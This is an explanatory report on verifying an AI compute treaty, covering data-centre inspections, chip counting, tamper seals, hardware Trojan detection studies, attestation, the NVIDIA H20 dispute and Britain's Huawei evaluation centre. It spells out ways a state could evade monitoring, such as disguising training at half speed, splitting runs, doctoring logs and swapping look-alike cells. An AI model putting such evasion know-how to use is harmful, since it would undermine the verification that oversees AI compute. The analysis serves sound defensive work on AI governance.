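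How much notice inspectors can safely give depends on what the inspected party has to hide. An operator could probably reload the approved firmware in a few hours, so even a day's warning might be enough to hide a change of software. Refilling an empty hall with racks, cables and cooling would take far longer. Short notice therefore matters more for checking hardware safeguards than for counting chips, although the Malaysian smuggling case shows that a determined owner can also fake a count.

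Any visit needs the host state's consent, and Wasil and colleagues point out that obtaining it may itself allow time for concealment. Under the draft agreement, the council approves challenge inspections by consensus. Taken alone, this rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious but would not reveal what was in the building.

Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because this would make verification much harder. A state could turn inspectors away from such a site for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

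### Counting the chips

Once inside, the inspectors have to establish how many chips are there. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 AI chips with 72 in each rack, and a team of two needs ten minutes per rack:

100,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 1,389 racks

1,389 racks × 10 minutes ≈ 13,890 minutes ≈ 230 hours

One team working eight hours a day would need 29 working days, or nearly six weeks, and the operator could move racks overnight from a counted hall to an uncounted one. Ten teams could finish in about three days. Alternatively, a single team could lock and seal each hall after counting it, but then nobody could repair anything inside until the count was over.

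Inspectors could save time by checking a random sample, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Suppose that 14 of the 1,389 racks, or 1 per cent, are empty or contain cheap substitutes. A random sample of about 270 racks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and would take 45 hours instead of 230. If only one rack were missing, the same sample would have a one in five chance of finding it. A rack of 72 H100s has more than four times the computing power that the draft agreement allows outside declared sites, so the sample could easily miss a diversion that broke the treaty. A full count on the first visit and samples on later visits would be a reasonable compromise, provided that something protects the counted racks between visits.

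Inspectors can use the electricity meter as a rough cross-check. At full load, 100,000 H100s and their servers draw about 130 megawatts, so a much higher reading, after allowing for cooling, would suggest undeclared equipment. A low reading is harder to interpret because the chips may be missing or just idle. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison is difficult if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

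A careful count is good evidence against a simple shortage of chips, and it may also reveal chips the owner never declared. It does not detect convincing substitutes or altered chips.

### Matching each chip to the register

Inspectors compare each chip's identifier with the register to find substitutes. At ten minutes a rack, they have just over eight seconds per chip, which is enough to scan a code but not to take anything apart. Cooling equipment usually covers the chips in a working rack, so the quickest way to collect the identifiers is to have the servers report them. But the inspected party owns the servers and could program them to report whatever list the inspectors expect.

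Copied labels pose the same problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against an adversary. They would prefer to identify each chip by its secret key, if the key can be protected from extraction, or by a physical feature that nobody can reproduce.

If the identifiers are sound, a chip that is absent from the register must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a smuggler, and an identifier that turns up at two sites means that either someone has copied it or the owner has moved the chip between visits. But this step can't detect a chip that its owner has altered or one that left the factory with a backdoor, because both still have their original identifiers.

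Honest mistakes in the register would also produce mismatches. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, a register of 100,000 chips would produce 100 of them. Inspectors would spend their time on clerical disputes if they treated each one as a violation, but if they routinely tolerated 100 mismatches, the operator could swap 100 chips without being challenged. The parties would need to agree beforehand how quickly the operator must explain a mismatch and with what proof. Inspectors could also open some of the racks concerned and look at the chips directly.

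### Seals and enclosures

Wasil and colleagues say inspectors should check hardware integrity, among other things, and cite the IAEA's individually identifiable seals as the main precedent. Scher and Thiergart list ways to make tampering visible afterwards: video surveillance, seals or special packaging on the chips, and possibly remote attestation. Some of these would require new chips, but inspectors could apply others to existing chips with temporary physical access.

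Neither scheme settles where the seals should go, and the choice greatly affects how much work inspectors have to do. In the illustrative data centre, sealing every rack door would take 1,389 seals. Each seal would break whenever a technician opened the door, and inspectors would then have to recheck all 72 chips in the rack. If each rack held 18 removable trays with four chips apiece, sealing the trays instead would take about 25,000 seals. A repair to one tray would then break only that tray's seal and leave the rack's other 68 chips undisturbed. But inspecting 25,000 seals would take much longer than inspecting 1,389, especially if each one had to be compared with a photograph of the original.

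A seal can show that someone has opened a tray since the last visit. But many chips will already have been with their owners for years, so inspectors would have to examine some of them before applying the seals, in case they have already been altered. Seals also don't protect the firmware, since an operator can load new firmware over the network without touching the rack. To check the firmware, inspectors need attestation, which depends on keys and reference values.

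### Reviewing the records

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine records of large training runs, along with activity logs kept by the chips, to see whether the chips ran only approved programs and stayed within agreed limits. They name doctoring the logs as an obvious way to evade inspection. A log is only as reliable as the safeguard that produces it, so inspectors who doubt the safeguard cannot use its log to confirm that it works.

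Records that different people keep for different purposes are harder to falsify. The manufacturer records its deliveries, the operator's technicians log their repairs, and the draft agreement would add records of every transfer and certificates for every destroyed chip. If a delivery note lists 500 replacement chips and the repair logs account for only 300, inspectors can ask about the other 200. A state that controlled both the manufacturer and the operator could still forge a consistent set of records, but staff might reveal the forgery. The schemes all rely partly on whistleblowers or interviews. According to Wasil and colleagues, a tip from an insider can direct inspectors to evidence they would otherwise overlook.

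Some records concern what the chips were doing. An operator could keep a simple list of the jobs it ran, but Scher and Thiergart point out that it could split one forbidden training run into several entries that look harmless. Measurements of power use and network traffic could help check the list. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a state that disguises training by running it at half speed. If training normally keeps chips 40 per cent busy, they would then be 20 per cent busy, the same as in ordinary use of a finished model. The run would take twice as long, which a government might accept. A stronger test is re-execution, in which someone runs part of the declared computation again to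 see whether it gives the declared result, but that requires a computer both sides trust.

### Watching the entrances between visits

Portal monitoring is meant to stop the operator from removing chips after the inspectors have counted them and left. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough, as long as both sides could monitor them. They also suggest pointing cameras at the chips inside the halls, though inspectors would probably want to install these themselves. These cameras might record someone exchanging a chip or opening a server.

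The guards at the entrances would have to search people as well as vehicles and recognise an AI chip among all the other electronics that pass through a data centre every day. Inside, a technician working on an open server may block a camera's view, and a small change to a circuit board looks much like an ordinary repair. A firmware change wouldn't be visible on camera at all. Scher and Thiergart also mention monitoring network traffic, but mainly to prevent the theft of AI models.

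The alternative is to keep inspectors at the site permanently. In the illustrative data centre, four full counts a year by teams of two would take about 1,850 working hours, roughly one person's annual work. Keeping two inspectors at each of two entrances day and night would take about 35,000 hours a year, nearly 19 times as much. That would require at least 17 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. Votkinsk had up to 30 inspectors for a single factory, so this number is plausible for one very large site, but it would be hard to sustain at hundreds of smaller ones.

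Continuous presence therefore takes more labour, but after one full count the inspectors only have to record what changes. The operator avoids having a large team disrupt its halls every three months, though it has to accept foreign officials on its premises for years. The draft agreement starts with this arrangement, giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They would visit less often once better safeguards inside the chips made that possible.

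### Repairs and replacements

In a large data centre, some chips will fail every day. If 5 per cent failed each year, again as an illustration, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. By the time its owner updated the register after 90 days, more than 1,200 entries would be out of date.

A dishonest operator could use repairs as an excuse for tampering, since a technician has a legitimate reason to break a seal, open a server and install a different chip. The faulty chip may then leave the building, and the operator can easily explain a missing chip by saying it broke. Under the draft agreement, a broken or surplus chip therefore counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged for certification of its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or sell parts from them without permission.

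The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad. The technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, the owner may move the chips first and report the transfer as soon as possible. The technical body then checks that it took place as described.

An operator that replaced 14 chips a day could not wait two weeks for each one, but it could keep registered spares in a sealed room on the site and put the faulty chips in another until there were enough to destroy together. Large shipments of spares would then need notice, while daily repairs would not involve a transfer between sites. Resident inspectors who spent ten minutes on each exchange would need a little over two hours a day. Inspectors who visited every three months would find over 1,200 replacements and a similar number of broken seals, with only the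 operator's records and perhaps some video to explain them.

The spares themselves still need checking under this arrangement, because an altered chip could enter the site as a replacement with a valid identifier and complete papers. The inspecting party would have to pick some spares at random for closer examination before they were installed. The draft also requires faulty chips to be destroyed under supervision, which may be a commercial problem because a manufacturer may want them back to find out why they failed.

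### Protecting the operator's secrets

A leading developer's data centre may contain unreleased models, customers' data and military work. How much of this an inspector sees depends on the purpose of the visit. Officials checking a training run under the draft agreement would review all its code and data, under supervision and with a log of what they looked at. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend in person and approve the run in writing. They could not take away any data or electronic storage devices.

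Scher and Thiergart consider even stricter precautions for inspectors who read code. The inspectors might have to live at the site and limit their contact with home for a period. What they learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI kept developing quickly. Few experienced engineers would welcome these conditions, and they would already be hard to recruit because of the pay gap.

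Inspectors who check only the hardware need much less access. They can count racks, scan identifiers and examine seals without seeing any code. The visit would still reveal how the operator arranges, cools and connects its chips, and the other side would learn from the register how much computing power each site has. The operator would also worry about the scanners and cameras that inspectors bring in, as Soviet officials did about CargoScan.

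Secrecy also conflicts with the most thorough hardware tests. Inspectors would need to take some chips to a laboratory to look for altered circuits. An AI chip comes packaged with memory, so an operator could argue that removing the chip breaks the rule against taking away storage devices. A treaty that relied on laboratory tests would need an explicit exception, and probably an agreed way to erase a chip without erasing the evidence of tampering.

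### How soon inspectors could do this

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design each measure and put it into practice:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking identifiers on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeter | High | Under 2 years |
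| Chip identities that are hard to forge | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Seals, packaging and cameras that reveal tampering | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Enclosures that disable a chip when someone opens them | Medium | 1 to 5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means something still has to be invented, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year. The estimates assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Wasil and colleagues take a similar view of data-centre inspections, arguing that the expertise already exists but someone still has to decide what standards the inspectors should apply.

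Miles Brundage and co-authors are more pessimistic about the most demanding audits. They divide audits into levels and hold that the highest, which includes short-notice visits and destructive testing, is not yet feasible.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Counting chips and comparing identifiers shows whether the declared equipment appears to be present. Destructive testing, in which a laboratory takes a chip apart, can show whether someone has changed it, but it requires a trustworthy reference design, suitable laboratories and an owner willing to give up the chips. Scher and Thiergart do not promise this within a year either. They allow up to five years for confirming that nobody has tampered with a chip, which they consider easy if the chip was built or packaged to show tampering. The ratings of under a year therefore apply to a visit that would catch careless cheating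 and large shortages, but not a state that had made good copies.

The main obstacle to short-notice visits is political. IAEA inspectors already make them, sometimes with only two hours' warning. A team with a register and a scanner could do the same at a data centre if the treaty gave it the right to enter. Scher and Thiergart start by assuming that the political will for this exists. Without it, even the simple count could take many years to arrange.

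### Why hidden sites would escape

All these steps take place at sites that a state has chosen to declare. Whether an undeclared site can be found depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find one with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a site with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

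A state could exploit this by dividing its chips among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, with 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but a government could easily afford an added cost of, say, 30 per cent. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so the sites would become harder to detect over time.

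Because such sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart trust tracking chips from the factory more than searching for buildings. Scher and colleagues insist on also finding the existing chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had two million AI chips and the registers covered 95 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, enough for the training run in the example.

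## Checking that the chips themselves are unaltered

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits. If someone makes the change during design or manufacture, checking serial numbers and seals will not reveal it, and software updates cannot remove it.

The inspecting party may fear that its rival has ordered chips whose meters undercount, while the inspected party may distrust a foreign supplier. Either could check by taking some chips apart and comparing them with the design.

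### From the finished chip back to the design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how such a comparison could work. It assumes the hardest case, in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the data-centre operator and the user may all be helping the same government to cheat. Much research on hardware security assumes that only the factory is dishonest, so it can treat the designer's plans as a reliable standard, but rival states could suspect those plans too.

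For the chip's circuits, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. The designer discloses the design. This includes a description of the circuits in a specialised programming language, and the layout, which is the geometric plan that the factory follows.
2. Inspectors draw chips at random. A laboratory strips each one layer by layer and photographs every layer with a scanning electron microscope.
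3. The laboratory checks that the photographs match the layout.
4. Engineers check that the layout carries out the circuit description and contains nothing else.
5. Experts search the circuit description for backdoors and other weaknesses.
6. If they find a weakness, the parties stop using the chips, cancel their cryptographic keys or verify compliance by some other method.

The semiconductor industry already strips and photographs chips to investigate faults and settle intellectual property disputes, but Baker and colleagues class the stripping, the scanning and the circuit check as technically ambitious when the result has to convince a hostile state. They list comparing a scanned layout with the circuit description as an open research problem, which they call hardware design attestation, and note that such problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Engineers could instead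 rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

A chip can match its design and still contain a backdoor that the designer put there, so inspectors would also have to search the description for backdoors. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a design meets its specification, could help, but it is laborious and hard to apply to something as complex as a whole AI chip. Inspectors could limit the work to the small security module that holds the keys and checks the firmware. They would then have to confirm that this module controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

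The designer may object to disclosing anything, since the design of a leading AI chip is among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest the loss may be smaller than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly taken much of this information already. The parties could also run the comparison on a secure computer that reveals only whether the chip matches. But the inspecting party would then need some other reason to trust that computer's own chips.

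### How many chips to take apart

The laboratory destroys every chip it examines, so the parties need to know how few will do. If f is the share of altered chips and n the number examined, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, for example, each chip drawn has a 99 per cent chance of being unaltered. The chance that 300 in a row are all unaltered is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, which leaves a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. The next table applies the same 95 per cent standard to a stock of 100,000 chips. The cost is based on a price of about $31,000 per chip, in line with the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025, and excludes laboratory work.

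| Altered chips | Share of the stock | Chips to examine | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 | About $9 million |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About $94 million |
| 10 | 0.01% | About 26,000 | About $810 million |

For ten altered chips, the formula gives about 30,000, while the exact calculation gives 26,000. The formula assumes that the mix of altered and unaltered chips stays the same after each draw, which is nearly true when the sample is small but not when a laboratory has destroyed a quarter of the stock.

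Sampling therefore detects widespread alteration well but is likely to miss a few altered chips. Factories print circuits through patterned plates called masks, so a change to the masks appears on every chip made with them, and a laboratory that can recognise the change needs to examine only one. A factory could avoid this by using a separate set of masks for a small part of the batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) treats this as a realistic threat wherever the gain outweighs the price of the extra masks, and gives interference with military operations as an example. A government trying to evade a treaty might well decide that the extra masks were worth the price too.

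The number of chips inspectors must examine depends mostly on the share that is altered, and much less on the size of the stock. This makes replacements expensive to check. If a site with 100,000 chips received 5,000 new ones a year, inspectors would have to destroy about 290 of the new chips, or about 6 per cent, to be 95 per cent sure of finding an altered one if 1 per cent were altered. That is nearly as many as they would have to destroy to check the whole site.

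The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the sample has to double, from about 300 to about 600 in the first case.

### What a few altered chips could do

Ten altered H100s would be of little use for secret training on their own. They would need more than three years to complete the smallest training run that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty bans. They could do more harm as part of a large group. Baker and colleagues consider a cluster in which most chips record their work accurately and a few do not. The altered chips could exchange data without recording it. An altered general-purpose processor, the part of a server that gives the AI chips their instructions, could also make unaltered chips do work that never appears in the records.

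Each chip could be designed to work only with neighbouring chips that present a certificate signed by the inspecting party. This would keep out chips that lack the agreed safeguard. It would be less useful against a chip that was altered at the factory and later given a genuine certificate because nobody noticed the alteration.

A state worried about espionage has even more reason to fear small numbers of altered chips. One in the right server might expose cryptographic keys or part of a secret model, although an attacker would still need a way to get the data out of the building. Inspectors therefore need non-destructive tests that they can run on every chip.

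Electrical tests are the cheapest option. Engineers run the chip, compare its answers with the expected ones and measure how much power it draws. They would probably miss a hidden circuit (a Trojan) that does nothing until it receives a rare signal. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* explores another approach, which is to map the magnetic field above a working chip and look for unusual patterns. Its experiments used reprogrammable chips in place of chips manufactured with Trojans, so they don't establish that the method works on AI chips. Devices outside the chip could also check its work without anyone opening it.

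### Finding changed circuits in photographs

The main public evidence on whether a laboratory can recognise an altered chip comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 conference paper by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They worked with chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation with smaller, more densely packed circuits.

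Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the test. One member of the team had designed the chips and still had the design files. Nobody could alter a finished chip, so he altered the files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. His colleagues, who did not know what he had changed or where, took several thousand photographs of the chips' lowest layers and used an algorithm to compare them with the files. The algorithm compared standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a chip's logic.

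The team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one per 3,000 cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and machine learning would solve this problem.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same photographs to find out whether better equipment would be enough. Its new method compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. To reduce the effect of dirt and noise, the method combines up to 50 photographs of each type of cell into one pattern. The table gives its results for the 24 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another.

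| Generation | Found by the 2023 method | False alarms | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every change, including the three that the older one had missed. It raised too many false alarms at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright blemishes in those photographs for vias. The older method uses the whole image and is less affected by such blemishes, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together. The analysis is practical for chips of this size. Once the photographs had been taken, the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop and a few hours of an analyst's time.

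These results measure how well the method finds the changes Puschner's team happened to make, but a competent cheat would choose changes that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of equal-width cells that do different jobs, and scored their similarity as the share of vias that line up when one cell is laid over the other. If 12 of 16 vias line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the two via patterns are identical.

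Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but every generation had some that were nearly indistinguishable. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one pair with a score of 1, and the 28-nanometre chip had five. The average score was also higher for the 28-nanometre chip, at 0.5 compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older generations. Dorschel and colleagues tested their own method on swaps within the five identical pairs, and it missed most of them. Sharper photographs would help little, because the vias in these pairs are in the same places.

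They also found, in a computer model of a small processor, that swapping a handful of look-alike cells removed the barrier between ordinary programs and protected memory, where a chip stores secrets such as its keys. They did not manufacture the altered processor. If a similar change were possible in an AI chip's security module, the altered chip might pass both attestation and visual inspection.

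Chip designers can prevent this attack by using none of the look-alike cells, so that anyone who inserts one creates a visible mismatch. For the 28-nanometre processor, leaving them out increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. This would be a sensible requirement for future treaty chips, but it would not protect the millions of AI chips already in use.

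Dorschel and colleagues limit their claims to a cheat who swaps one standard cell for another. A factory wholly under a hostile government's control could also change the electrical properties of the silicon without changing the visible layout. More specialised microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but applying it evenly across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence exists against a factory with no restrictions at all. Baker and colleagues mention supervising manufacturing as an alternative or an addition to sampling. Supervision may be the more promising option against such a factory, but it would mean placing inspectors inside plants that guard their methods closely.

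### How far the methods are from current AI chips

TSMC makes the H100 and its Blackwell successors with versions of its 5-nanometre technology, several generations beyond the newest chip in the German experiments. Since about 2012, leading factories have also built transistors with a raised fin instead of a flat channel. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from finished hardware, found that published work on chip imaging mostly covers the generations from 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four papers dealt with finned transistors, and none with the newer design that followed around 2022. The review concludes that nobody can properly verify current-generation chips.

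That conclusion concerns only published research. The equipment costs millions of dollars and, according to Karadağ and colleagues, is used mainly for national security and protecting supply chains. Government laboratories may be well ahead of the universities, but a state that used a secret method to accuse its rival could not easily convince anyone else. Published work is also often hard to reproduce. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results with only seven of the 30 sets of data or software that researchers had released with their papers.

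Size is as much an obstacle as detail. The German team's chips had several hundred thousand cells each, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Suppose, for illustration, that these make up five billion cells. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a single chip would produce about 1.7 million false alarms. An analyst who spent a minute on each alarm would need around 15 years to check one chip, and the smallest of the samples above contains 300 chips.

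Computers could resolve many of these alarms. Inspectors could also examine only part of the chip, which Baker and colleagues recommend as one way to save time. A security module with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms, less than a day's work. But a Trojan elsewhere on the chip would go undetected, so the method suits an agreement that relies on one well-protected module better than an attempt to show that the whole chip is clean.

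Baker and colleagues also propose stripping many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so this could take 100 copies. It would be much faster, but it assumes that the copies are identical. It would reveal a change that the factory had made to every chip, but if only one copy were altered, in one layer, the laboratory would have a 1 in 100 chance of examining that layer in that copy.

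X-rays might eventually let inspectors check the chips without destroying them. According to *New X-ray world record*, in 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and their partners produced three-dimensional images of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show its smallest connections. But they first had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a hair, and they used the beam of a large research accelerator. An earlier method from the institute doesn't require cutting a sample out of a flat chip, but its resolution is coarser, at about 19 nanometres.

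Smaller machines are slower and less precise. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), physicists scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, and estimated that two hours would have been enough for similar quality. An H100 chip has an area of about 800 square millimetres. If its circuit layers were 5 micrometres thick in total, one machine would take about 760 years to scan them at two hours per 1,200 cubic micrometres.

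Inspectors would also have to examine the packaging, where thin layers of wiring connect the chip to its memory. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) covers CoWoS, the TSMC packaging technology that NVIDIA uses for its AI chips, and reports that X-ray images do not show some of this wiring clearly enough. It suggests designing packages to be easier to inspect, but as with the look-alike cells, this would help only with chips that have not been made yet.

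### What attestation can add

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can't use it on chips that stay in service. For those they would have to rely on attestation, which Baker and colleagues consider relatively straightforward if the underlying hardware is sound. It would therefore make sense to image a sample of chips to gain confidence in the hardware, and to use attestation on the rest.

The check relies on the chip's first start-up program to measure the software that follows, and a malicious version of that program could hide itself by reporting the approved measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the laboratory may also have to scan the memory that stores the program. Manufacturers often burn the program into the chip during production, so the owner cannot replace it later, but the manufacturer cannot fix it either.

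Rivals would also need reference values that neither has to accept from the other. They could produce these together by simulating an approved start-up on a secure computer and recording the measurements. They would have to make sure that the designer never had a copy of the chips' secret keys, and agree on how to cancel a stolen key.

A correct report in the morning does not prove that the chip was running the same firmware in the afternoon. Inspectors could send requests at unpredictable times and require quick answers, though this may be impossible at a site that has no outside connection for security reasons. A counter inside the chip could instead record how long the chip runs without approved firmware, but the laboratory would then have to examine the counter's circuit too.

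All this assumes that the inspected party cannot interfere with the hardware while it is in use. People with physical access have already defeated some commercial attestation systems. An inspected state would have the same access, so inspectors should treat a valid report from an unguarded server as useful evidence, but not as proof.

### The dispute over the H20

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to answer questions about backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied the allegation and argued that hackers could exploit any such feature.

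China was in a better position than most inspectors would be, because its laboratories could buy H20s and destroy as many as they liked without asking anyone for access. If they had found a hidden circuit, they could have published the photographs and invited other owners of the chip to repeat the test. The regulator published no such evidence when it summoned NVIDIA. Finding nothing would have proved much less, because the laboratories did not have NVIDIA's design. They would have had to work out the purpose of billions of transistors from images alone, and published methods do not yet cover chips of that generation.

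NVIDIA could not prove its denial either. It could have handed over the design, at great commercial risk, but China would still have had to check that the design was harmless and that the chips matched it. Even if a large sample had passed, a few of the other chips delivered could have been altered.

The allegation also did not depend on a hidden circuit, because a later firmware update could add a shutdown function to a chip with harmless circuits. NVIDIA signs the firmware updates that its chips accept, and Baker and colleagues identify a designer's power to sign updates as a risk in its own right. Chinese operators could partly protect themselves by refusing any update that their own experts had not examined, but they would wait longer for security fixes.

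## Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment

For about ten years, Huawei, a Chinese company and one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, let engineers vetted by the British government read the source code of products it sold to British phone and broadband operators. The government wanted to manage the risk of having a Chinese supplier in its critical networks. China's regulator lacked this kind of access when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20. The British case left an unusually detailed public record of one state checking technology from another it distrusted, although the engineers examined mostly software, and a company rather than a state had agreed to the inspection.

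### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and operated under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes it as funded by Huawei but staffed by experts independent of the company. That independence had limits, since Huawei set the centre's budget and staff pay followed Huawei's grades, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*.

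The government's main safeguard was control over who worked at the centre. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, usually for six months. Between April and December 2015, 359 people applied and the centre made 12 offers. Three recruits failed clearance in 2017 and had to leave, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The staff grew from 30 in 2016 to 39 at the end of 2019. When the centre needed a new director in 2015, a panel chaired by an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chose one. A Huawei executive sat on the panel, and Huawei ratified the appointment.

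Huawei supplied source code and equipment, which the centre tested in copies it built of the operators' networks. It evaluated 10 products in 2015 and 42 in 2019. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. From 2012, the centre reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself, as it did in 2019.

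From early 2014, an Oversight Board supervised the centre and reported to the government every year. Once the NCSC was created, its head chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and the operators. Under the terms of reference in the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

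The Board also had the accountants Ernst & Young check each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found no major concerns, though Huawei sometimes delivered material late. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of the centre's nine hardware requests. The Board accepted that this had not harmed the centre's work. It was more worried that a contractual matter had limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine.

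### Was the inspected code the code in use?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The engineers in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If someone in China added a secret password to a base station's login code before compiling it, the base station would accept that password even if an engineer in Banbury had checked the source code and correctly found none.

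The Reproducible Builds project (2017) warns that a malicious person may have compiled the binary, or that the compiler itself may be compromised. The solution it promotes is for the inspector to compile the same source code independently and compare the result with the supplier's binary. In Britain this was called binary equivalence. The two files could differ, as long as the engineers could explain the differences.

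The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016 and delivered the code again during 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones.

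Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. The centre found computers that still held files from earlier builds, and compilers that could produce different results from the same code. Some components had the same version number but different contents. The NCSC's predecessor had demanded proper control of code and tools in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of these faults in a report, but Huawei rejected the findings.

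Huawei and the centre tried to correct the process for four products. By mid-2018 they could repeatably build one, a broadband product, but no operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The Oversight Board welcomed this but noted that binary equivalence was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's process.

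A perfect match would have shown that the engineers had read the right code, but, as the Oversight Board pointed out in 2019, it would not have made the code secure.

### How the Board lost confidence

In May 2016, and again in a 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, the Board concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its later reports were less reassuring:

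| Date of report | Work covered | Board's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2015–16 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| July 2017 | 2016–17 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| July 2018 | 2017 | Only limited assurance |
| March 2019 | 2018 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| September 2020 | 2019 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| June 2021 | 2020 | Individual faults corrected, no overall improvement in quality |

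The Oversight Board gave two main reasons for the change in 2018. The first was that nobody could trace the software in use back to the inspected code. The second was that many products relied on another company's old operating system, which would lose its normal support in 2020, although Huawei planned to keep some of the products in service for longer.

The 2019 report was the harshest. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's commentary, called it the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei products by any national government. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. It also compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software to check whether promised improvements had worked. The older version contained 70 full copies of four different releases of OpenSSL, a widely used security library.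 The newer one had only six copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so the code looked safer than it was.

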